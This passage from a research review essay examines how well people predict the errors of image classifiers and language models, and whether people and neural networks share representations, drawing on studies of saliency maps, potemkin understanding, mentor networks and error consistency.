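Saliency maps helped people foresee errors and made their other predictions only slightly worse. Examples helped less and worsened the other predictions more. Folke and colleagues write that maps helped about four times as much as examples on adversarial photographs, but their coefficients, 1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples, differ by a factor of about two. They suggest that maps work well on these photographs because the maps show that the classifier has relied on a strange feature. Even with maps, people foresaw fewer than half of the errors.

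Without explanations, people did no better or worse on natural adversarial examples than on standard errors. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), which used the same kind of task with 89 images, also mentions pilot work that found no clear difference between the two. Belief projection is therefore not limited to photographs specially chosen to be hard.

Saliency maps did no better in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), where people who saw them correctly predicted 60.7% of a network's outcomes overall. On misclassified images, they correctly predicted 43.8% of outcomes when the network had missed the category in question and 49.2% when it had wrongly reported that category. The paper points out that a map can highlight only features with a specific location in the image, and doesn't show how much those features will affect future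 classifications.

Saliency maps may even do harm. According to the review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), an experiment by Stock and Cisse found that the maps made people agree more often with a network's wrong labels for adversarial images. A map that makes the wrong label "flagpole" look reasonable could help someone predict the error and also stop them from objecting to it.

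### Are machines harder to predict than people?

To judge whether people are especially bad at predicting machines, we need to know how well they predict other people at the same task. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, made this comparison with a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The 119 students in the experiment first played 30 rounds themselves and landed successfully 10.5% of the time on average. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of 40 recorded flights, 20 by a neural network and 20 by a human, and predicted whether each would succeed. They earned money for correct predictions but received no feedback during the task.

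Students who knew whether the network or a human was flying correctly predicted 62% of the network's successes and 54% of its failures. They correctly predicted 70% of the human pilot's successes and 66% of the human's failures. The difference was much the same among students who did not know who was flying, so it came from how the pilots flew and not from prejudice about machines.

Kandul and colleagues note that all these results are better than the 50% expected from random guessing, but a student who answered "success" every time would have scored about 60%, because about 60% of the recorded flights succeeded. Weighted by the numbers of successes and failures, the informed students' scores were about 68% for the human and 59% for the network, which is no better than answering "success" every time.

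The researchers attribute the gap to a difference in strategy. Human players usually steadied the ship above the landing area and then came down. The network tended to fly outside the flags and slide back along the ground. People may have misread this unfamiliar manoeuvre. Sliding may also leave the outcome uncertain until late, so the clips of the network's flights may have contained less information about how they would end. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

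The students were also unaware of the gap, since they estimated their own accuracy as about the same for both pilots. Students who were better at the game did not predict more accurately, though they thought they did. On average, students whose landing rate was 10 percentage points higher estimated their accuracy about two points higher. Being good at a task is evidently not enough to foresee how a differently trained system will fail at it.

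### Practice without feedback

Neither Kandul and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues told participants after each prediction whether it was right, so their results describe people's first guesses about an unfamiliar machine. People might improve considerably with feedback. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, used a "mentor" network to predict the errors of another, the "mentee", so there are regularities to learn, but it is unclear whether people could learn them. A fair test would correct people's predictions during training and then use new kinds of picture, to see whether they had learned how the network goes wrong or only that it often does.

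One large study of language models comes a little closer to testing feedback, because participants saw whether a model had answered one question correctly before they predicted how it would do on another.

### From one answer to the next

People use some of a chatbot's answers to decide what else they can trust it with. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule people follow in doing this the human generalization function. They asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again about the first. The questions came from 79 tasks in two widely used test collections, with subjects including law, chemistry and logic puzzles.

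In a pilot with random pairs of questions, most people did not change their estimate. Few people would treat a correct answer about a television sitcom as evidence of skill at arithmetic. The researchers therefore used BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to change people's minds, and collected 18,972 judgments in all. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right. Errors also had more effect than successes. For random pairs, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

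People seem to be reasoning here as they would about another person. Someone who fails an easy question will probably fail a hard one, but passing the easy one is little evidence that they will pass the hard one. The language models of the time did not follow this pattern. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. It kept track of Claire as football players swapped positions, but lost track of Alice in an almost identical puzzle. It also correctly stated what Hume thought morality was based on, but answered incorrectly when asked whether stabbing someone or taking away a child's games was clearly wrong. People who saw the first answer in each of these pairs became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

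Because people choose which questions to give a model, a more capable model can give worse results in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user might correctly limit the first model to arithmetic but wrongly trust the second with all of mathematics, and so get more errors from the second.

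Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in real models by scoring each question as *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*). Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the probability people give to a correct answer, and α sets how much weight the model's errors carry. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α), so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 a threshold of 99%. The researchers rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 was the best of eight models at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it was the worst, with 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca was the best, with 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

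The reversal is tiny and could be noise, since it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions and uses BERT's estimates in place of people's beliefs. Its direction makes sense, because a strong model gives people more correct answers to generalize from. The level of the scores is more informative than the difference between them. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions that the model gets wrong. A score near 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that people would give the model slightly more than a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly, whichever model it is.

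### Easy questions are not safe questions

People who succeed on hard problems usually succeed on easy ones too. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined whether the same is true of language models. They tested 32 models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They used a study with human participants to score each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, where the score is the percentage of people expected to fail it.

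The models made more errors on the questions that people find harder, so a person's sense of difficulty was a useful guide on average. But people could not rely on the models completely at any level of difficulty, even the lowest. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no model in the LLaMA family answered even 60% of the easiest questions correctly. Success sometimes depended on how a question was worded. For example, a model might fail at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeed at "3913 + 92 =".

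Newer models, which were larger and had more training on human feedback, also tended to give a plausible wrong answer where earlier ones had often avoided the question. Zhou and colleagues report that human supervisors frequently overlooked errors on difficult questions. A person who used difficulty to predict errors would therefore not expect the errors on easy questions, and would often miss those on hard questions even when looking for them.

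All of these models are now obsolete, but newer models are still inconsistent. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 evaluation of twelve models on automating medical assessments, ran each model three times. Several made no errors when they completed the task but failed entirely on another run. Someone who had seen only one successful run could not have foreseen the failure. The difficulty of the questions would not have helped them predict it, because the task was the same each time.

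### Confidence in an answer already given

It should be easier to spot an error after seeing the answer than to foresee it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read questions along with a language model's explanation of its answer, and estimate the probability that the answer was right. The multiple-choice questions were hard enough that most participants had to judge by the explanation. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

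People overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this. The researchers sampled questions to cover high and low levels of model confidence about equally, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions in the three sets, so participants who expected the models' usual performance would have guessed too high. But the sampling can't explain why longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

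Steyvers and colleagues then varied the explanations' opening words to express low, medium or high confidence. When the stated confidence matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were more accurate, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' internal probabilities thus contained information about likely errors that was missing from their usual explanations.

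This remedy depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, finds that current models are still overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A model that reported its confidence faithfully would therefore still give too little warning on hard questions, where people most need it. However, Moore and *Beyond accuracy* (2026) measure the models' own confidence and consistency, not how well people predict the models.

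### Good definitions, bad examples

A fluent explanation can also mislead people about what else a model can do. A teacher normally assumes that a student who can define a haiku can recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask why this inference works for people and whether it works for language models.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat each way of understanding a concept as a function *f* that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, with *f*\* as the correct function. People could misunderstand a concept in endless ways, but in practice they do so in only a few. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong, and all their haikus will be wrong in the same way. A short test can therefore be enough to show whether a person understands the concept. Mancoridis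 and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if every human way of understanding the concept that agrees with *f*\* on those questions also agrees with it everywhere else. A language model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, answer all the keystone questions correctly, and still go wrong elsewhere. They call this potemkin understanding, after the false-front villages to which Goodfellow and colleagues had compared image classifiers.

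Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. On concepts they had defined correctly, the models failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. When asked whether a given example fitted, they were wrong about 28% of the time (a reported failure rate of 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing). In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with words that did not rhyme, and then answered correctly that they did not rhyme.

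Mancoridis and colleagues say that no person would give this combination of answers. However, they did not give the tasks to people and relied on their own judgment that someone who understood the concepts would not make such errors. Their judgment is convincing for the rhyme but less so for the psychological biases, where the models had to classify internet forum posts that experts had labelled. A layperson who could define a bias perfectly might well disagree with the experts. Students also misapply definitions that they can recite. Without a human comparison, the failure rates don't show how much of the problem is peculiar to machines.

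The researchers next asked whether the models had a consistent but wrong version of each concept or no stable version. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then asked it, in a separate query, whether the concept applied to what it had produced. The two answers conflicted about 11% of the time, which gives an average incoherence score of 0.22, again on a scale where 1 means guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea.

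Scores varied widely between models, though. GPT-4o scored 0.64 for incoherence, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, scored only 0.04. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed about half of the editing tasks, more than GPT-4o did, so incoherence cannot explain most of its failures. It may have applied some concepts consistently but drawn their boundaries differently from the people who graded it, or it may have understood the concepts but had trouble with the editing.

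These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The argument about keystones does not depend on those rates. Exams work for people because examiners know how people tend to go wrong. Someone who hears a model define consent well and concludes that it will recognise consent in practice is relying on that same knowledge of people.

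## Does foreseeing an error require sharing the representation behind it?

If people can tell that AlexNet called a golden blob a bagel, they and the network seem to have detected something in common. The argument from this observation to a shared representation has three steps.

1. People predict a network's errors more often than chance.
2. The best explanation is that people respond to the same features of the image as the network does.
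3. To respond to the same features is to share a representation.

Zhou and Firestone cautiously accept the first two steps. They infer some similarity in the features that people and machines prioritise "or can prioritize", and suggest that adversarial images share "core visual features" with the objects that networks mistake them for. The words "can prioritize" leave open that people use these features only when a task pushes them to. They do not claim that people and networks share a representation, though a reader could easily draw that conclusion.

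We can be confident that people beat chance at predicting a network's answer when they know the answer is wrong and can choose from a short list. The inferences drawn from this are much weaker, because people could succeed in several ways without sharing the network's representations.

### Other ways to predict an error

The experiments with competitive foils suggest that people can often reject wrong answers by colour or shape. The popularity of the labels also suggests this. When Zhou and Firestone offered 48 labels, the network's label was among the five most popular for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance. But another label was the most popular for 75% of the images, and Dujmović and colleagues calculate that the network's label ranked ninth in popularity on average. People may therefore have used some of the same features as the network, such as colour, but only coarse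 ones.

People can also judge how hard an image is without knowing what the network will call it. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021, *Trivial or impossible*) showed people pairs of photographs, one that every network in a group classified correctly and one that every network got wrong. Participants with no background in machine learning picked the easier photograph 81% of the time (chance was 50%), and even the least successful scored 72%. A sense of difficulty could therefore explain much of people's success in predicting whether a network will err, but not in naming the wrong label it will give.

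People might predict a network's errors by applying a theory of the machine instead of simulating it. To simulate a network, a person looks at the image and reports what it brings to mind, which works only if the two systems are alike in the relevant way. A theory doesn't require this likeness, so someone who has read that classifiers tend to label shadows "sundial" can predict that label for a new shadow without seeing a sundial in it. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* makes this point about the altered digits. Participants knew that a machine had misread the digit, so they looked for whatever might have misled it. Their success would show that people can work out what misleads a machine, but not that they process images as it does.

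However, a theory about the machine poorly explains the results for patterned fooling images, because people agreed with the network just as often when nobody had mentioned a machine.

People would normally acquire such a theory from feedback. Feedback can't explain Zhou and Firestone's results, because their participants went from one image to the next without learning whether they had been right. But it might well explain how a radiologist who has worked with the same system for months can foresee its errors. That skill would show only that the system's errors follow a pattern people can learn.

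A common cause is harder to distinguish from a shared representation. Bagels are round and golden in bakeries and in photographs, so a person and a network can each learn to associate golden rings with bagels without representing that association in the same way. Similarly, a mercury thermometer and an electronic one agree because both track the temperature, although one represents it as the height of a column and the other as a voltage.

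Meding and colleagues found evidence of a common cause among networks themselves. They compared 13 networks that differed in design, training settings or random starting point, with an average accuracy of 69%. If the photographs had been equally hard and the networks had erred independently, all 13 would have been right on fewer than 1% of the photographs. Instead, all 13 were right on 48.2% and all 13 were wrong on 14.3%. Eleven networks chosen to be radically different from one another showed much the same pattern. When the researchers removed the photographs that nearly all the networks got right or nearly all got wrong, many pairs of networks shared hardly more errors than would be expected from their accuracies.

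Part of this drop was inevitable, because the researchers had removed the photographs on which the networks agreed. Still, any two networks could have kept agreeing about the rest. Much of the original agreement therefore seems to come from the photographs themselves, and a person could resemble none of the networks in particular and still foresee that most of them will get a hard photograph wrong.

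A common cause is compatible with people and networks responding to the same features, but it undermines the inference that they therefore share a representation.

### A network that predicts another network's errors

If prediction required a shared mechanism, a network that predicts another's errors should resemble the network whose errors it predicts. Han and Zhang trained "mentor" networks to predict whether another network, the "mentee", would classify an image correctly. The mentor receives the same image as the mentee. During training, the mentor also learns to reproduce the scores that the mentee gives to each label, while the mentee stays fixed. Han and Zhang averaged the mentor's accuracy on images that the mentee got right and on images that it got wrong, so a mentor that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

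Their best mentor averaged 70.4% on ImageNet photographs, including blurred, noisy and adversarial versions. By the same measure, the people in Yang and colleagues' study who saw no explanations scored about 59%, though the pictures were different and a correct guess was easier to register. The mentor did only modestly better than simple methods. A rule that predicted the mentee was correct whenever the mentee's confidence was above 70% scored 65.1%.

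Han and Zhang tested mentors that shared their mentee's design and mentors that did not. They used two designs, ResNet50 and the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them with one another. One comparison used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A transformer trained on a ResNet50's responses to adversarial images predicted that network's errors with 73.1% accuracy, while another ResNet50 reached 61.9%. The transformer may have done better because transformers are better at learning this kind of task. Mentors trained on a mentee of one design also predicted the errors of a mentee of the other design nearly as well, though they had not been trained on those errors. They had apparently learned what tends to cause errors in image classifiers in general more than what is peculiar to one network.

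A mentor can also foresee an error that it wouldn't make. Han and Zhang mapped the parts of an image that most affected each network. In an adversarial photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, the mentee responded mainly to areas away from the bird, while the mentor still responded to the bird. In an ordinary photograph that the mentee correctly labelled "baseball", the mentee relied on the background and the mentor on the ball's stitching. Han and Zhang conclude that the mentor doesn't just copy what the mentee has learned. But these are only a few examples, and the maps don't show how a network represents the areas that affect it.

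Other results suggest that some imitation helps. In one comparison, mentors that learned to reproduce the mentee's scores were 64.9% accurate, compared with 59.3% for those that did not. Every mentor had also learned to classify ImageNet photographs before its new training began, so it had much in common with the mentee from the start. The experiment shows that a predictor need not share the design or weaknesses of the network it predicts. Testing whether prediction can work with no overlap in representation would require a mentor that had learned about the world from quite different material.

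### Looking like a duck and looking to be one

Even if people and AlexNet respond to the same golden curve, they could use it differently, because people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A snakeskin shoe, for example, looks like a snake in some respects without appearing to be one. A classifier's labels can't express this distinction, but Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks might draw it too "if they could".

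In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) takes this proposal to mean that networks successfully model people's judgments of similarity but were never trained to distinguish what something resembles from what it appears to be. If so, a network might either represent this difference but have no way to express it, or not represent it at all.

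Researchers could test whether a network internally distinguishes real objects from lookalikes by training a simple classifier on its activations. The classifier would learn the distinction from some categories, such as snakes and snakeskin shoes, and then be tested on ducks and rubber ducks. If it succeeded, the network probably had the distinction and lacked only an output for it. Nguyen and colleagues found a little evidence against this when they retrained a network with an extra label for fooling images, and it mostly learned to recognise a style of drawing. But that label covered one narrow kind of image, and they had not set out to teach the network about lookalikes in general.

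### When people fail to foresee an error

Successful prediction doesn't prove that people share a network's representation, and Firestone's distinction between competence and performance also suggests that failure doesn't prove they lack it. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly, a long sentence with several nested clauses can overload a listener's memory even if the listener knows its grammar.

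Firestone proposes three ways to keep such limits from distorting a comparison between people and machines. Researchers can give the machine human limits, for example by blurring its input as the eye would. They can give people the machine's limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Or they can give each a version of the task that suits it.

He illustrates the last of these with a study by Ullman and colleagues. People could recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph that showed its cockpit and wheel, but their accuracy dropped steeply when the patch was any smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same patches fell only gradually, and Ullman and colleagues concluded that human recognition works in a fundamentally different way. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped steeply too.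 People and networks still relied on different parts of the picture, but the supposed difference in how they recognise objects disappeared.

Predicting a network is also a task with its own demands, so people could fail at it even if they shared the network's representations. In the spaceship game, students mispredicted about a third of a human pilot's flights, though they presumably understood the game much as the pilot did. Belief projection is likewise a mistake about the classifier, and it is weak evidence of how people themselves represent the photographs. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that subtle adversarial changes affect people too, so people may even respond to something in an image that they couldn't name in a prediction task.

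Defenders of similarity risk blaming every failure on some limit of performance. Firestone proposes identifying the limit, removing it and seeing whether the failure goes away. His example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised by people. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught Nim American Sign Language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more reasonable to conclude that chimpanzees lack the underlying capacity. The same approach would work for images of static. If people can't see the network's "robin" because they are poorly sensitive to faint patterns, then amplifying those patterns should let them see it. If they still can't, that explanation becomes much less convincing.

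### Patterns that people cannot detect

People might also fail to foresee a network's errors because the network relies on something real that human senses miss. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to a person can be vivid to another bird. A birdwatcher who can't foresee which male a female will choose may still have the concept of a bird.

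Buckner considers whether the patterns behind adversarial errors are real in this sense. Some researchers dismiss them as accumulated noise. Others regard many of them as non-robust features, which carry information about the label. A network trained only on adversarial images with apparently wrong labels can still classify ordinary photographs correctly, so it must have learned something about the correct labels from the hidden patterns in the adversarial images.

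Human judgment alone can't settle which features are useful. Buckner recalls a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time or blue after it. Every emerald seen before that time is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why scientists should expect later emeralds to be green rather than blue. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice features that helped their ancestors survive. That gives some reason to trust the features that seem natural to us, but no reason to think that all the others are useless, and a network may be able to use some of them.

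Buckner adds a third possibility, that some of these patterns are artefacts. An artefact is a systematic pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare in a photograph. In his most detailed example, from signal processing, a computer approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, however many waves the computer adds. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height. A doctor could use it to time a heartbeat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

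People can learn to predict artefacts without being misled by them. Anyone who understands the Doppler effect expects the pitch of a train's horn to fall as the train passes, and knows that the horn itself hasn't changed. If a network's errors come from artefacts, someone who has studied those artefacts could foresee the errors in the same way. If the errors instead come from real patterns that people can't detect, people might fail to foresee the errors even if they had much the same concepts as the network.

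Buckner recommends telling real patterns from artefacts by looking for the same pattern with many different methods. The fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way provide some evidence of this kind. Two networks picked at random agreed on these images more than 90% of the time, so the pattern behind the label was not peculiar to one design. But all ten networks had learned ImageNet's categories, so their training may have given them the same artefact. The reviewers of Dujmović and colleagues' article usefully suggested training two copies of AlexNet on separate sets of photographs to see whether they agreed about each other's adversarial images.

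### How much should a correct prediction count?

A correct prediction is strong evidence of sharing only if it would have been unlikely without sharing. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that people share a network's representation and that they merely guess from superficial features. An easy test, with random foils, would come out above chance 95% of the time if people share the representation and 85% of the time if they guess. When the result is above chance, the probability of sharing becomes

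0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 53%.

The result fits the idea of sharing very well, but it fits guessing almost as well, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. Now suppose that a harder test would succeed 80% of the time under sharing and only 20% of the time under guessing. A success would raise the probability of sharing to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20) = 80%.

Under the same assumptions, failing the easy test would be more informative than passing it. People would fail 5% of the time if they shared the representation and 15% of the time if they were guessing, so a failure would lower the probability of sharing to 25%.

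Repeating the easy test would not help much, because people who can eliminate labels by colour in one experiment can usually do it in the next. Eight successes would raise the probability of sharing to 71% if each were independent evidence, but eight similar experiments may provide little more evidence than one. The example also simplifies the choice, because people may share some features with a network and guess the rest.

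### A test that could separate sharing from guessing

A better experiment would use images for which sharing and guessing lead to different predictions. Researchers could find photographs that several networks of about equal accuracy misclassify in different ways. Meding and colleagues' results suggest avoiding photographs that nearly all networks get right or wrong, since these reveal little about any one network. Participants would see a photograph and choose among the networks' wrong labels and labels that other people found tempting. A general sense of difficulty would not help them choose, and colour or shape would rule out few options.

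If people foresee errors by sharing a network's representations, they should be best at predicting the networks whose internal arrangement of images is most like their own, which researchers would measure separately. They should also change their predictions when the network changes its answer. To test this second prediction, researchers would make pairs of images that differ by an equally visible amount, with the difference changing the network's label in only some of the pairs. Someone who guesses from colour and outline would have little reason to respond differently to the two kinds of pair.

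Several comparison groups would help to rule out the other explanations:

- One group would read a list of the colours and shapes in each image without seeing it. Their score would show how far elimination alone can go.
- Another would see the images and say what they show, with no mention of a machine. If they agreed with the network less often than the people who were predicting it, the predictors would probably be using a theory of the machine.
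- A third would learn the right answer after each prediction and then face new kinds of image, to show whether feedback teaches a rule that carries over.

The researchers would also need a realistic standard of success. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* proposes that people should match the machine on every image, at the machine's rate. That is too strict, because two people would not match each other that closely. A fairer standard is how well people predict other people's labels for the same images, and how well two networks of the same design agree after training on separate photographs.

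Even a clear success would show only that people and the network respond alike to this set of images. To test whether people and the network share a concept, the researchers would have to add cases such as the rubber duck and the snakeskin shoe, and let both answer that an object resembles the category but doesn't belong to it.

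## Do people and networks make the same mistakes?

If people share a network's representations, they should tend to misname the same pictures it does, as well as be able to foresee its errors. Researchers can test this by asking people to name the pictures themselves, without having them guess the network's answers.

Equal accuracy is not evidence that a person and a network make the same mistakes. If each names 90 of 100 photographs correctly, they may have failed on the same ten, or each on a different ten. Counting the photographs on which both succeed or both fail isn't enough either, because two accurate observers will both succeed on most of them anyway. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, point out that two observers who are each 95% accurate must overlap in this way on at least 90% of images, even if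 they never fail on the same one.

### Overlap beyond chance

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they call error consistency. (The 2026 evaluation of medical assessments has the same short title but is a different work.) The measure is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to check whether two raters agree more than chance would make them:

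κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

The observed overlap is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected overlap is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated, which is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) for observers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂. A kappa of 0 means that the errors coincide no more often than they would by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they coincide completely.

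Suppose one observer is 90% accurate and another 80%. The expected overlap is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If the observed overlap is 0.80, kappa is 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. Out of 100 images, the observers get 10 and 20 wrong. They are both wrong on five of the same images, compared with about two if their errors were unrelated.

These two observers could never reach a kappa of 1. Even if all ten errors of the better observer were among the other's twenty, the overlap would be 0.90 and kappa 0.62. A low kappa may therefore reflect a difference in accuracy as well as a difference in which images each observer finds hard. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that when the accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of trials on which one observer would have to copy the other, if their answers were otherwise unrelated.

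Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann regard shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, since systems with matching outputs can still work differently internally.

### People, networks and a brain-inspired network

The 2020 study compared people with 16 standard networks, all trained on ImageNet. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". Ten people saw line drawings, black silhouettes and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Two people saw ordinary photographs.

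On the cue-conflict images, error consistency was 0.331 between people but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, by then eight years old, was slightly more consistent with people, at 0.080. CORnet-S, a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system, reached only 0.066 with people, although it then led a benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings. Its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so its errors were much more like ResNet-50's than like a person's.

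The networks were also more consistent with one another than people were. The highest consistency, 0.793 on line drawings, was between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ in design and number of layers (121 and 18). Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

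Part of the contrast may come from the measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes some of the low consistency between people and networks to their different accuracies, and some of the high consistency between networks to shared biases in their decisions. For example, two networks that both overuse the label "bird" will tend to get the same birds right and the same other pictures wrong. In that paper's data, which come from monkeys' brains, networks were only about as consistent with each other (average kappa 0.23) as monkeys were (0.22), and less consistent with the monkeys' brains (0.13).

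### More data, closer errors

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of altered images. The sets included sketches, silhouettes, and rotated, blurred, low-contrast or noisy photographs. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in a darkened laboratory.

The best networks now matched or beat people's accuracy on most of these sets, but they still got different images wrong. On 12 of the 17 sets, more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs), accuracy predicted error consistency (kappa) almost perfectly. People were still more accurate than the networks on these five, so a network that improved also came closer to people's accuracy, which by itself raises the highest kappa it can reach.

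The network with the most human-like errors was CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million images with text from the web. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people but had low error consistency with them. Geirhos and colleagues also relabelled ImageNet with CLIP's answers and trained a ResNet-50 on those labels, but the ResNet-50 was no more robust as a result. They found that the combination of CLIP's type of training and its design mattered.

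They suggest that networks resemble one another because they exploit the same shortcuts in the same data. If so, two networks of the same design trained on very different datasets should make less similar errors than two networks of different designs trained on the same dataset, and they report evidence of this. The finding fits Meding and colleagues' results, which suggested a common cause, and it points to the training photographs as that cause. People did not learn to see from those photographs.

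### Generative classifiers and blurred input

A different type of classifier then came closer to people. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, used text-to-image models, such as Google's Imagen, to choose labels for existing pictures. They measured shape bias, which is how often an observer names the shape in a cue-conflict image, out of all the times it names either the shape or the texture. People's shape bias is 96%. The generative models Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti scored 99%, 93% and 92%.

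Imagen also had the highest error consistency with people at the time, 0.31. One possible explanation was that it can generate images, which would hint that human vision also relies on an internal model of how things look. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler explanation in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels before processing it, which removes fine detail. The researchers blurred pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, an openly available network of CLIP's type, to classify, without retraining the network.

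| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, filter fitted to people's answers | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

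Blurring its input images was enough to raise OpenCLIP's error consistency with people above Imagen's and give it a shape bias like people's. Wolff and colleagues showed that lost detail could explain Imagen's score, but they didn't test Imagen on sharper images, so they haven't shown that it does. Still, their result removes the main reason for attributing the score to Imagen's ability to generate images.

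The human eye also loses fine detail, and the early visual system loses more when a picture appears only briefly. Wolff and colleagues therefore tried a filter based on older measurements of human contrast sensitivity, which gave an error consistency of 0.365. This result is more persuasive than the 0.38 in the last row, because they fitted the filter in that row to the same human answers they used to score it.

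Firestone had recommended giving machines human limits before comparing them with people, and doing so made a large difference here. Some of the gap in errors came from differences in the detail that reached each system, rather than from how it used that detail. However, blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's, and kappa can be higher when accuracies match. This makes it hard to separate the effect of removing detail from the effect of matching accuracy.

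This is a general problem for comparisons with very accurate networks, because a network that makes no errors has a kappa of 0 with everyone. Wolff and colleagues calculate that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, for a hypothetical classifier with 67% accuracy, and that the limit falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. They suspect that high accuracy fundamentally conflicts with high error consistency, because a machine that outperforms people must use features that people don't. That doesn't quite follow, since a machine might use the same features and make fewer slips.

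### How certain are the scores?

Researchers reported kappa for years without saying how uncertain it was. Klein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the recorded trials and recalculating kappa each time. In their simulations, even 400 trials left a 95% interval about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in the 2021 study. They recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer, with accuracies around 75%.

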